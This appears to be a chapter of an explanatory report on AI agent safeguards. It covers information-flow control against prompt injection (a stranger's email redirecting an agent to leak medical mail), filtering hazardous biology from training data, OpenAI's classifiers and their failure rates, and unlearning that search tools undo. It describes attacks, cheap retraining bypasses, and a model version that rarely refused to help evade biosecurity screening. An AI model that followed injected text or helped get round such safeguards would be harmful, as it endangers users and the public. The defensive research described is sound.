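An agent that leaks its user's email causes a different kind of harm, which the user usually wants to prevent. Even if the user gave the agent an innocent task, text in a fetched page or an incoming email can redirect the agent to do what the text's author wants.

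Developers train models to resist such text and add classifiers to detect it, but these defences sometimes fail. Information-flow control, an older method from computer security, restricts where data can go, on the assumption that they will fail. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) describe FIDES, a version they built at Microsoft for agents.

Software outside the model attaches two labels to every piece of data. The confidentiality label lists who may read it, which for an email means the sender and the recipients. The integrity label records whether the data are trusted. The user's request is trusted, while the text of a web page or an email from outside is not.

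When the agent combines data, the labels combine too, and the stricter label wins. Only people who may read all the parts may read the result. If one text has the readers {Müller, Jonas, Eva} and another has {Müller, Eva, Paul}, then a summary of both has

{Müller, Jonas, Eva} ∩ {Müller, Eva, Paul} = {Müller, Eva}

Similarly, one untrusted part of the context makes the model's whole output untrusted. The software can't determine which parts influenced the output, so it gives the output the combined label of all of them.

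Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against two rules. Under the trust rule, a call with consequences may run only if everything that influenced it is trusted. Under the reader rule, the agent may send data to a group only if every member is permitted to read it. Both checks are ordinary comparisons that the model can't override, however persuasive the text it has read.

### One mailbox, step by step

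Müller asks her agent to summarise the caterer's latest email and send the summary to Jonas, who chairs the sports club. Her inbox contains three new emails:

| Email from | Permitted readers | Text |
|---|---|---|
| The caterer, copied to Jonas | Müller, Jonas, the caterer | Untrusted |
| Her doctor, about coeliac disease | Müller, the doctor | Untrusted |
| A stranger, written to redirect the agent | Müller, the stranger | Untrusted |

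A simple agent puts all three emails into its context. The context is now untrusted, and Müller is the only person who may read everything in it. The stranger's text leads the model to request a call that would send the doctor's email to the stranger. The software refuses under both rules, because untrusted text influenced the call and the stranger is not a permitted reader.

But it also refuses to send the summary to Jonas, for the same reasons. Müller's diagnosis is safe, but the agent can't do what she asked.

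FIDES solves this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. The software stores the text of each email and gives the model only a placeholder. The model still receives the senders' addresses, which a mail server can verify, and uses them to pick the caterer's email. A separate model with no tools summarises that email, and the software stores the summary under another placeholder, with the caterer's label. The main model then outputs a request to send this placeholder to Jonas.

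Only trusted information influenced the decision to send and the choice of recipient, so the call passes the trust rule. FIDES can allow untrusted text in the message itself. Jonas may read the caterer's email, so the call also passes the reader rule. If the main model had mistakenly included the doctor's email in the summary, Müller would have been the summary's only permitted reader, and the software would have stopped the call. A malicious sentence in the caterer's email could still corrupt the summary, but it couldn't change where the summary goes.

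Some tasks require the main model to know something about an email's contents, such as whether it asks for a meeting. A developer can then limit the separate model to answering yes or no. An attacker may be able to influence that answer, but a one-word answer can't carry new instructions to the main model.

### Attacks stopped and tasks lost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and 36 attacks hidden in the data agents fetch. With GPT-4o and no checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent. With the checks on, none succeeded against any of the agents. FIDES without the checks let 21 through, so hiding untrusted text is not enough by itself. These counts exclude cases that the researchers thought the benchmark had scored wrongly.

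The checks also stopped legitimate work. When nobody was attacking, the agents completed these shares of the tasks:

| Setting | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, checks | FIDES, checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93% | 20% | 48% |
| Average | 84% | 42% | 50% |

The checks halve the number of tasks the ordinary agent completes, and FIDES recovers little of the loss. In the travel setting, FIDES does worse than the ordinary agent with checks. Many travel tools are allowed to act on untrusted information as long as nothing confidential leaves, so the checks don't reduce what the ordinary agent completes there, while under FIDES, GPT-4o often mishandled the placeholders. With o1, a stronger model at the time, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, compared with 41% with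 GPT-4o. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably make fewer such mistakes.

However, better models can't recover all the lost tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for instance to schedule a payment. The trust rule is meant to prevent this, because the software can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), researchers are still looking for ways to finish a task after a check has blocked it.

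The protection also depends on correct labels, and a company's old files usually have none. FIDES controls the data an agent sends but not what an observer can infer from its behaviour. If the agent visits a gluten-free bakery's website only when an email mentions coeliac disease, the visit reveals information about the email to the bakery. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such indirect leaks because that would forbid almost any outside call after the agent had opened a private file.

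### Why public facts pass the checks

These checks would not have stopped the agent that found the cat's name. Everyone may read a public web page, so everyone may read a combination of 20 public pages:

everyone ∩ everyone = everyone

The rule for combining labels excludes a reader from the whole only if at least one part already does. Scattered public facts exclude no one, so the rule lets anyone read them together, even though the harm comes from the combination. The pages are untrusted, but that matters only for calls with consequences, and the agent has only searched and answered its user. Costa and colleagues treat answers to the user as harmless because their system exists to protect the user. The cat's owner is not the user and has no say in the labels. In Nissenbaum's terms, the labels cover the senders and recipients of information but not the person it is about.

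A developer could label types of information, such as addresses, employers and pets, and stop an agent that collects too many types about one person. But the software would need to know which pages concern the same person, and when an agent is investigating an anonymous account, that is what it is trying to find out. The rule would also block a biographer, or an employer checking a reference.

Information-flow control can help if the starting text is still confidential. If a hospital labels its patient interviews as readable only by staff, its agent can't put details from them into a web search, because the search company isn't a permitted reader. That protection ends when the hospital publishes the interviews with the names removed. Anyone can then run Kimi K3 on a private server and give it the interviews, and no one else sets the labels, runs the checks or sees the log.

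## Hazardous biology removed from training and supplied by search

Research that helps virologists develop vaccines can also help someone develop a weapon. One way to keep such dual-use knowledge out of a language model is to filter it from the training data. By mid-2025 several large developers said they did this, but none gave precise details of what they removed or how well it worked. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained a series of models from scratch, with and without filtering, and published the results. They also tested what a filtered model does when the missing information appears in its context.

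### Filtering half a billion documents

Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which contained extra scientific text. The models were weak even for 2025, because the researchers stopped training once the unfiltered one could answer half the questions in WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice benchmark. WMDP-Bio covers proxy knowledge, which is harmless in itself but closely related to what a weapon maker would need, such as laboratory techniques for working with viruses. It contains no instructions for weapons.

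To build the filter, O'Brien and colleagues had another language model pick out scientific terms from 15,231 papers on these subjects. They kept 6,178 terms that were much more common in such papers than in general biology. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the training data, so a simple text search was enough for about 92% of documents. A small classifier, trained on almost 200,000 labelled documents, checked the rest. It removed a document if any part had more than about a 1% probability of being hazardous, so the researchers accepted many false alarms to miss very little hazardous material.

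A stronger version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more of the terms. It removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in the final, more scientific part. A weaker version used the classifier in the final part only and removed 5.0% of the documents there. Even with the classifier running on all the data, filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

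The list of terms is crude. It includes "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly", and a paper that mentions both may have nothing to do with weapons. In a test on labelled papers and web pages, the list caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous.

### What the filtered models knew

Multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, where random guessing would score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer without showing it the other options, adjusted for length, and counted the most probable answer as its choice.

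| Test | No filter | Weaker filter | Stronger filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, options shown together | 43.0% | 34.0% | 35.4% |
| Hazardous biology, options scored separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 47.1% | 54.1% | 47.3% |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | 55.8% | 55.8% | 55.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as random guessing when the options were scored separately, but stayed nine or ten points above it when they could compare the options. Some of that gap is probably test-taking skill, but the researchers can't rule out that some knowledge got through the filter. Filtering hardly changed the models' general abilities.

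O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching a filtered model false biology, on the theory that wrong beliefs would be harder to correct than ignorance. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers to include errors, then added the rewritten papers to the training data. This often raised the model's score on the hazardous questions. They suspect that the false papers still familiarised the model with the subject, which helped it guess.

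O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering works for facts but not for attitudes, because an exact laboratory fact comes from a few documents, whereas a model can be rude or agree to a bad request without special knowledge. The hypothesis fits the results so far. Earlier researchers who filtered out toxic text found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones.

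### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone who downloads a model can train it further. Safeguards added to a finished model, including most unlearning methods, usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on the papers the filter was meant to exclude, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, and the models still showed substantial resistance. That is more than ten times the retraining that the other safeguards withstood.

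The filtered models also remained ignorant of the hazardous material after the researchers trained them on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biology. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a safeguard that suppresses knowledge a model already has. A company that trains a downloaded model on its own documents could therefore accidentally disable such a safeguard, but it is unlikely to teach a filtered model virology.

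Still, 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and O'Brien and colleagues note that someone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. They expect good training material to be harder to get than computing time, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. How far this would hold back a real attacker is a guess, and they leave it to future work.

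### With the missing text in the context

The researchers built a new test from the abstracts of 1,000 biology papers to find out what happens when a filtered model gets the information from elsewhere. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote one multiple-choice question for each abstract. Each question had to be one that an expert could answer without the abstract, but that a non-expert would find hard without it and trivial with it. Each model took the test with and without the abstracts.

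The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the context. Filtering had kept the facts out of the weights, but the models could still read English and knew enough general science to follow an abstract. So if an agent has web search, data filtering alone gives little protection against any fact that the search can find.

Filtered models with circuit breaking did resist answering the hazardous questions, even when the prompt contained the answer. Circuit breaking is extra training that changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. For hazardous texts, it pushes the cosine between the old and new activations towards zero, so that they no longer resemble each other. For harmless texts, it keeps the two close together. However, no combination of safeguards worked when the researchers both retrained a model and supplied the abstract.

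A model that can't use a virology abstract probably can't summarise it for a vaccine researcher either, and the test does not measure this drawback of the safeguard.

The experiment was also easier than a real search. The researchers gave each model the right abstract and a question designed to be easy to answer with it. A real agent has to know what to look for, choose between papers and notice when one is wrong, and a model that was not trained on the subject may do this badly. Filtering could therefore hinder an agent more than the result suggests. The study did not test this, because its models were not agents and never ran a search.

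### Does filtering work on larger models?

Llama 3.1 70B is ten times the size of the *Deep Ignorance* models. Several 2026 studies look at how the effect of filtering changes with model size, but they use smaller models, so conclusions about large ones are extrapolations.

The trend is mostly encouraging. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge and removed individual tokens instead of whole documents. This reduced medical ability as much as removing documents did, with less harm to other abilities. The effect grew with model size. In their largest models, filtering set medical learning back as much as a 7,000-fold cut in computing would have. Those models had up to 1.8 billion weights, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*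 (2026).

Working on single tokens makes sense if the hazardous knowledge comes from a small part of each document, and there is some evidence that it does. *Bergson* (2026) presents software for tracing a model's abilities back to its training data. It retrained one of the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models on hazardous papers and estimated how much each token contributed to the model's new knowledge. Leaving out the most influential 10% of tokens reduced the model's performance about 20 times as much as leaving out a random 10%.

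Besides filtering out text, a developer can add training steps that make that text less probable. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did this with medical text while the rest of training continued on filtered data. At one billion weights, someone retraining the model to match an unfiltered one needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone.

Results for specialised biology models are much less reassuring. These models work with protein or genome sequences instead of ordinary text, and their developers often rely on filtering. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of protein models with 8 million to 3 billion weights. They found that filtering hurt the larger models more and that the damage cost more to repair. But an attacker who had the viral sequences could restore even the largest model's lost performance with about $80 of computing.

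Filtering may also remove less than it appears to. The developers of Evo 2, a genome model, excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from its training data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) found that the model's activations still contained information related to how harmful a virus is. A simple statistical method fitted to 37 examples could use this information to make predictions about 332 others.

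Protein models and chatbots learn different things, so the $80 figure doesn't carry over to a language model. But it does show that a safeguard can get stronger with every increase in model size and still be cheap to undo. This is possible despite a 7,000-fold setback in training because an attacker starts from the finished model and only has to add what is missing.

### Why the release matters

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, reports in *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify releasing a model's weights. Filtering is a reasonable choice for an open-weight model because it is one of the few safeguards that remain in place after the model is downloaded. A user who runs the model privately can leave out the developer's classifiers and connect any search tool. The developer can't block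 a site, inspect a search result or close an account. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post by EleutherAI, the research group behind the study, argues that refusal training and input filters can plausibly work only if the developer monitors every interface through which people can reach the model.

But the justification covers only what the model recalls. Once a user connects a search tool to a filtered open-weight model, the developer can no longer control which papers the tool fetches.

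With a hosted model, the developer can check the request, the search results and the answer, so filtering has a different use. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could keep dual-use knowledge out of its model and store it in a separate database, available only in conversations with trusted users. The model would then have to fetch the hazardous material rather than recall it, so the company could control access with tool permissions and record it in a tool log. This would not help if the same agent could find the material on the open web, so the company would still have to check the agent's search results.

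*Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) instead keeps hazardous sentences in the training data but puts a marker in front of them, so that the model learns which material to refuse. This avoids the damage that filtering can do to related, harmless knowledge. But the hazardous knowledge stays in the weights, so the method suits a hosted model better than one that anyone can retrain.

### OpenAI's precaution with ChatGPT agent

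On July 17, 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could search the web, operate a browser, run code and open a user's files. According to Fortune (2025), it was the first product OpenAI classed as having "High" capability in biology. Under OpenAI's rules, a model reaches that level if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Fortune wrote that the agent could do this, but OpenAI was more careful in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which describes the product's tests and safeguards. The company had no definitive evidence, but each recent model had been slightly better than the one before, and it decided to act before it could prove that one had reached the "High" level. The biosecurity organisation NTI, in *Risky Business*, praised the decision as the kind of precaution the field needs.

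OpenAI sorted biological content into three groups. The model had to refuse any help with weapons, and it could give only general answers about high-risk dual-use work, such as modifying or growing a virus. General scientific explanations remained available to everyone.

Because a trained model sometimes breaks such rules, OpenAI added two classifiers. The first is fast and decides whether a conversation concerns biology. If it does, the second, a slower reasoning model, decides which group the content belongs to and whether the user may see it. This monitor has to judge meaning, unlike the filters that look for song lyrics, because a laboratory procedure is just as useful in different words.

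The system covers all of the agent's traffic and scans users' messages, "external tool calls" and the final answer. The system card does not specify whether scanning a tool call includes scanning the page it returns. If the system scans only the query, a harmless-looking search could bring a hazardous paper into the context, and OpenAI would depend on the scan of the final answer to catch hazardous information. OpenAI acknowledges that users, who can see part of the agent's work while it runs, could briefly see forbidden information there even when the system blocks the final answer. It expects that information to contain too little detail to matter much.

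OpenAI also stops the agent from opening certain websites associated with harmful or illegal activities, but doesn't name them. Blocking websites can keep the agent off a criminal forum, but it is much less useful against dual-use biology, which appears in the same journals as the rest of biology.

### How often the checks fail

OpenAI tested each classifier separately. "Recall" here is the statistical term for the share of relevant cases that a classifier catches, and precision is the share of flagged cases that are relevant.

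| Check | What it should flag | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Conversations about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Weapons help and high-risk dual-use help | 83.8% | 64.7% |

The reasoning monitor's test consisted of difficult cases, including attacks that had fooled an earlier version, so it probably does better on ordinary traffic. If the two rates applied to the same conversations and the errors were unrelated, the pair would catch

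0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.80

or 80% of the hazardous answers, and miss 20%. The model's own training failed on 12.1% of the hardest prompts, written by people with doctorates relevant to biosafety. On the same assumptions, about 2.4% of those prompts would get a hazardous answer past every layer.

The assumptions are doubtful, because a prompt that misleads the model may mislead the monitor too, and attackers can keep trying. OpenAI argues that causing real harm would take weeks or months of questions, during which the company could notice the user and close the account. When it sent two days of test attacks to its enforcement team, the team banned every tester. Hired specialists made 179 submissions, 16 of which exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. OpenAI blocked those routes or decided on review that it could allow the content. The UK AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked across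 many requests, and OpenAI fixed those too.

About a third of what the reasoning monitor flagged in the test was acceptable, so honest users would sometimes be wrongly flagged. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for refusals in biology, describes the same difficulty across the industry. Some developers refuse broad categories of biology, which frustrates scientists, while others allow more and risk helping someone dangerous.

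OpenAI planned to ease this with trusted access. It would review the governance and security of customers in fields such as biodefence, then give those it approved detailed answers to dual-use questions, while still blocking help with weapons. By October 2026, OpenAI had extended the idea to its models for biologists. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) lists "trust-based access" among that model's safeguards.

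### When one layer was missing

OpenAI has continued to treat its newer models as High in biology and chemistry. It gave that rating to its updated GPT-5.6 models in August 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on November 17, have it too, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of tools, and reports that it checks all of GPT-6 Astra's tool-using work for outside customers. However, that system looks for misbehavior by the model, not for users seeking dangerous biology.

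Before GPT-6.2 Astra launched, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested it with different safeguards switched on. With the outer classifiers disabled, an early version rarely refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening, and it refused less often than earlier OpenAI models had under those conditions. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the organisation reported the problem on October 30 and received an updated version on November 6, which refused every such request. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused throughout.

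Ordinary customers would never have noticed the fault, because the classifiers compensated for it. If OpenAI had published the early version's weights, nothing would have compensated for it, and the company could not have fixed copies already downloaded. The episode also shows why outsiders should test each layer separately, since a company that tests only the finished product can believe that two safeguards work when only one does.

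### Is fetched information harmless because it is public?

Much of this effort is pointless if a search tool can find only what its user could have found anyway. O'Brien and colleagues themselves argue in a footnote that when a model can get hazardous information by searching, it probably offers limited help, since a person could use the search tool directly.

The argument is about the difference a model makes. If a person with a search engine succeeds at a task with probability s, and the same person with a search engine and a model succeeds with probability m, the model's contribution is

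m − s

If a page is public, s is greater than zero but not necessarily equal to m. The two are probably almost equal for a fact near the top of the first page of search results. But s can be close to zero, even though every word is public, if the fact is in one obscure paper or emerges only when someone combines several papers.

Search seems to have improved ChatGPT agent's performance on biology tasks. In OpenAI's system card, SecureBio reports that the agent did better than o3, an earlier model, on tasks that benefited from searching and combining sources, and about as well on tasks that gained little from it. On ten very difficult biology questions that required a thorough literature search, the agent answered four correctly, compared with an average of 1.5 for o3. This comparison favours the agent because SecureBio had chosen questions that o3 usually got wrong. SecureBio's virologists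 also found that the agent was better than earlier models at giving correct references to obscure publications. Seven other experts thought it could do days of research in minutes.

Comparing two models still leaves out the person. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had language models with novices who had only the internet:

| Test | Internet only | With language models |
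|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (VCT) | 5.1% | 27.7% |
| Work with human pathogens (HPCT) | 10.4% | 41.3% |
| Writing code to design DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% |

Across all the tests, access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, a factor of about three and a half. The study describes novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure seems to be a ratio of odds, p / (1 − p), rather than a ratio of accuracies.

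This is strong evidence against the simple form of the argument. The comparison group had access to the public internet and still failed most of the questions, so public pages were not enough to replace what the models contributed. The overall figures don't separate the contribution of the models' weights from that of any searches they ran, so they are evidence against treating public information as harmless in general, but not against search tools in particular.

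OpenAI's own test with novices gave a different result. People with scientific training outside biology took two quizzes about making dangerous agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one with search engines but no language model. On the quiz about abrin, a plant toxin, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without. On the anthrax quiz, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without.

These numbers are weak support for the public-information argument because the participants used the product with its safeguards on. If the agent refused to help, its users would do no better than people with a search engine, however much it could have told them. The test is evidence that the safeguards worked. It is also too small to rule out moderate help. OpenAI designed it to detect a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, which statisticians consider fairly large. The published ranges for abrin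 imply a difference of about 0.26, with a margin of error of roughly 0.4.

Both studies mostly measure answers written at a computer, and knowing how an experiment works is different from getting it to work. The experts who tried ChatGPT agent for OpenAI thought an inexperienced user would still need practical skill and judgment. They also found errors in its answers that could make someone with a little experience waste months of work and thousands of dollars. A direct test has to put people in a laboratory, and high quiz scores shouldn't replace its results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks for eight weeks. All of them had the internet, and half also had leading models without safety classifiers.

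Scientists are a concern as well as novices. In September 2026 Anthropic reported five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons, according to *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026). Scientists can find and understand papers without help, so a model helps them more by saving time or by working out things that nobody has published. OpenAI has begun to test whether its models can work out unpublished results. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an evaluation in which the model predicts the outcomes of 21 experiments whose results the researchers have not yet made public. If a model can do that well, the public-information argument does not apply, because the information has not been published.

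If the model helps by selecting and combining papers, checking search results one at a time will miss much of that help. Each paper may be acceptable by itself, as each public page about the owner of a cat was, and only the collection would be dangerous. A monitor would have to consider the whole conversation, and perhaps several conversations from the same account. OpenAI recognised in its 2025 system card that users might combine harmless pieces across sessions. It judged the risk low because novices had gained no significant advantage in its test. But the novices had 60 minutes for each quiz, and OpenAI expects a real attempt to take weeks or months.

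## Unlearned facts that agents find again

Retraining on filtered data is the thorough way to remove a memorized novel or private address from a model, but it is expensive, so researchers look for ways to change the existing weights instead. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish removing the influence of training data from suppressing what a model outputs. Most unlearning methods for language models only suppress outputs, making certain answers less likely without guaranteeing that the information is gone. A model with a search tool may also look up information it no longer recalls.

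### Two ways to make an answer less likely

An unlearning method usually starts with a forget set, which contains questions and answers about the unwanted facts, and often a retain set of facts the model should keep. Gradient difference applies the ordinary training loss to both. For a set D, that loss is

L(D) = −(average of log p)

where p is the probability the model gives to each correct token of an answer. A token with a probability of 90% contributes about 0.1 to the average, and a token with a probability of 0.1% contributes about 6.9. Normal training lowers this loss. Gradient difference minimises

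L(retain set) − L(forget set)

so each step makes the retained answers more likely and the forgotten ones less likely.

The loss on the forget set can grow without limit, because a probability can always get closer to zero. Training therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer, which can damage its recall of other facts that depend on the same weights.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) pushes less as it succeeds. Let r be the probability of a forgotten answer under the current model, divided by its probability under the original model. NPO minimises the average over the forget set of

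(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

where β is a small positive number that the developer chooses. At the start r is 1. As the answer becomes less likely, r approaches zero and so does the loss, which can't go any lower. Differentiating gives the strength of the push on each answer:

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

This is 1 at the start. With β = 0.1, it falls to about 0.18 once the answer is ten billion times less likely than before. A 20-token answer reaches that point when each token is about a third as likely as before.

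In this basic form NPO has no retain set, so nothing in the loss directly protects other knowledge.

### What a search tool brings back

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Forgotten in Weights, Recovered by Tools*, tested whether unlearning still works when the model is used as an agent. (They are a different team from the one that hid codes in agents' memories.) They used Qwen-3-4B, an open-weight model with 4 billion weights, and two benchmarks, one with questions about 100 famous people and the other with questions about the *Harry Potter* books, which the researchers had first taught the model. The tools included web search, Wikipedia, a database of summaries about famous people and a searchable copy of the *Harry Potter* text, so the agent could easily look up the answers.

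For the famous people, the score measures how many words of the correct answer appear in the model's response in the same order. The books benchmark has its own measure, but on both, a lower score means better forgetting.

| Model | People, no tools | People, tools | Books, no tools | Books, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.7 | 74.6 | 37.9 | 43.3 |
| After NPO | 44.6 | 68.6 | 9.7 | 29.8 |

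With tools, the unlearned model gave more correct answers about the famous people than the original model had given without them. Chen and colleagues call this tool-mediated recovery. To check whether the agent software was responsible, they ran the unlearned model in it with the tools disabled. The model scored 45.8, so nearly all of the rise came with access to the tools.

NPO had removed little about the famous people in the first place. A score of 44.6 is 77% of the original, and without a comparison model that never learned these facts, nobody knows how low the score should go.

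Some of the recovered answers came from the model's weights. One question described King's stories of horror and suspense and asked where he was born. Without tools, the unlearned model replied that Robert Louis Stevenson was born in Edinburgh. As an agent, it ran a search, reported that the results didn't give a birthplace, and then correctly answered from "general knowledge" that Stephen King was born in Portland, Maine. NPO had suppressed the fact when the model had no tools but left it available when the model ran as an agent. The 24-point rise therefore mixes fetched facts with recalled ones, and Chen and colleagues don't count how often the model recalled the answer.

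### Training an agent not to look

Because the developer of an open-weight model can't control its tools, Chen and colleagues added a second stage of training to change how the model behaves when it has them. The model works through questions as an agent, and a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B, scores each trajectory. For questions about forgotten facts, the rewards are:

| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
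| +1.0 | The agent refused or gave an uninformative answer |
| +0.3 | The answer was ambiguous and didn't clearly reveal the fact |
| −0.5 | The agent searched for the fact but didn't expose it |
| −1.0 | Information about the target appeared somewhere in the trajectory |
| −2.0 | The final answer revealed the fact |

An agent that finds the unlearned fact but doesn't reveal it still loses a point, so the rewards discourage searching for the fact as well as revealing it. For questions about other facts, a correct and helpful answer earns +1.0 and a needless refusal earns -1.0. Without these rewards, the model could score well by refusing every question.

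The training method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same question. The model produces four trajectories, and each one's advantage is

(its reward − the group's average reward) / (the group's standard deviation)

Suppose the four rewards are +1, −1, −2 and −2. The average is −1 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the advantages are about 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. Training makes the refusal more likely and the two leaks less likely. If all four attempts leak the fact, every advantage is zero and the attempts provide no training signal. Chen and colleagues therefore tried to include at least two safe answers, such as "I do not know", in each group about a famous person. Two further terms limit the size of each change and keep the model close to its state after NPO.

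The second stage greatly improved the agent's score on famous people, lowering it from 68.6 to 47.5. This was still above the 44.6 that the model scored after NPO without tools. On the books, the score fell from 29.8 to 15.8, compared with 9.7 without tools. A version with 8 billion weights improved even more on famous people, from 86.0 to 33.8.

However, the agent still called a tool for 63.6% of the questions about forgotten facts, down from 76.6%, so much of the improvement must come from what it does after a search. Some of its answers are strange. When asked who wrote *The Lurking Fear and Other Stories*, it named Ramsey Campbell instead of H. P. Lovecraft and added that "external knowledge" confirmed this. When it had to complete the phrase that Stephen King is the "King of" something, it answered "abilia". Both answers count as perfect forgetting because the score only checks for the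 right words.

The training also affected facts the model was supposed to keep. On questions about subjects related to the forgotten people, the agent's score fell from 60.6 to 55.8, although the larger model's rose. The new behaviour is easy to weaken. When the researchers added an instruction to retrieve information before answering, the score on forgotten facts rose from 47.5 to 59.6, undoing more than half of the second stage's gain.

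### A study in which search lowered the scores

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, got what looks like the opposite result. They describe three channels through which an agent can reach a forgotten fact: the weights, its memory and its tool calls. Their definition of success covers all three. Let S measure how far a trajectory reveals the target facts, and let R be the highest average value of S that any permitted way of questioning the agent can produce, through any of the channels. If A is the original agent, A′ the unlearned one and U an agent's usefulness on other tasks, unlearning succeeds when

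R(A′) ≤ ε₁ and U(A) − U(A′) ≤ ε₂

for two small limits that the developer sets in advance. An agent that leaks through one channel fails, however well the others hold. So does an agent that keeps its secrets by becoming useless.

The experiments are less strict than the definition because they use fixed prompts and score only the final answer, by its word overlap with the correct one. The facts come from TOFU, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each, and the models had to forget ten of them. Lin and colleagues applied three unlearning methods to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, then added a memory, a search tool over a fixed set of local pages, or both.

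Averaged over the six unlearned models, the search tool cut the score on forgotten facts from 29.7% to 12.9% and the score on retained facts from 34.9% to 17.3%. Since the agents also lost about half their score on the authors they should remember, the lower score on forgotten facts shows that they got worse at answering questions in general, not better at forgetting.

The two models failed in different ways. With the search tool, Qwen left between 24% and 58% of the questions unanswered, depending on the unlearning method and the set of facts. Llama always answered, and after two of the three methods it called the tool for at least 96% of questions, but its scores fell too. Either the search returned the wrong pages or the model used them badly. When asked about the author Raven Marais, one unlearned Qwen model with the search tool described the childhood of Simon Makoni.

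Lin and colleagues suggest that the changed weights may conflict with the search results. That is possible, but they never gave the search tool to the original models, so they can't tell whether unlearning caused the problem or the tool might have confused any model. Chen and colleagues did run this comparison, and their tools helped the original model, so their study is much better evidence about how models recover unlearned facts through tools. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores on retained facts limit what their own results show about this.

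### Were the forgotten authors in the search store?

A more basic problem is that, according to a caption in Lin and colleagues' paper, the memory and the search store "contain no record of the forget entity". If that is true, no agent could have found a forgotten fact by searching, so the low scores don't measure recovery.

Other parts of the paper contradict the caption. The search store holds all 200 authors and 4,000 facts in TOFU, including the ten forgotten authors, and the researchers built it from the same profiles as the memory. They conclude that memory can restore forgotten answers, which would be hard without a record of them. Their example about Raven Marais, one of the forgotten authors, also suggests that the memory held such a record. The unlearned model didn't mention the parents' professions without the memory, but correctly called the mother a zoologist with it.

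One result does fit the caption. Adding the memory raised the average score on retained facts by 22 points but the score on forgotten facts by only four, as if the memory lacked the forgotten authors. Unlearning could also explain this gap. In *Forget to Know, Remember to Use*, Peng, Afshar and colleagues (2025) asked unlearned models questions with the correct answer in the context. They also used TOFU and Qwen3-8B. Five of the six unlearning methods cut Qwen3-8B's performance by 13% to 100%. On a smaller model, gradient difference reduced performance almost to zero, and another method left the model producing only repeated syllables.

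The caption is probably wrong, then, and the memory probably did hold facts that the damaged models couldn't use well. Searching the released files for Raven Marais would confirm or rule this out.

### Why the best method became the worst

The results with memory are more informative. For Qwen, the scores on forgotten facts were as follows, compared with 43.6% before unlearning:

| Method | Weights only | With memory | With search | With both |
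|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 20.9% | 22.0% | 4.1% | 14.5% |
| KL minimization | 16.8% | 30.1% | 14.9% | 36.9% |
| NPO | 21.9% | 27.5% | 10.7% | 18.3% |

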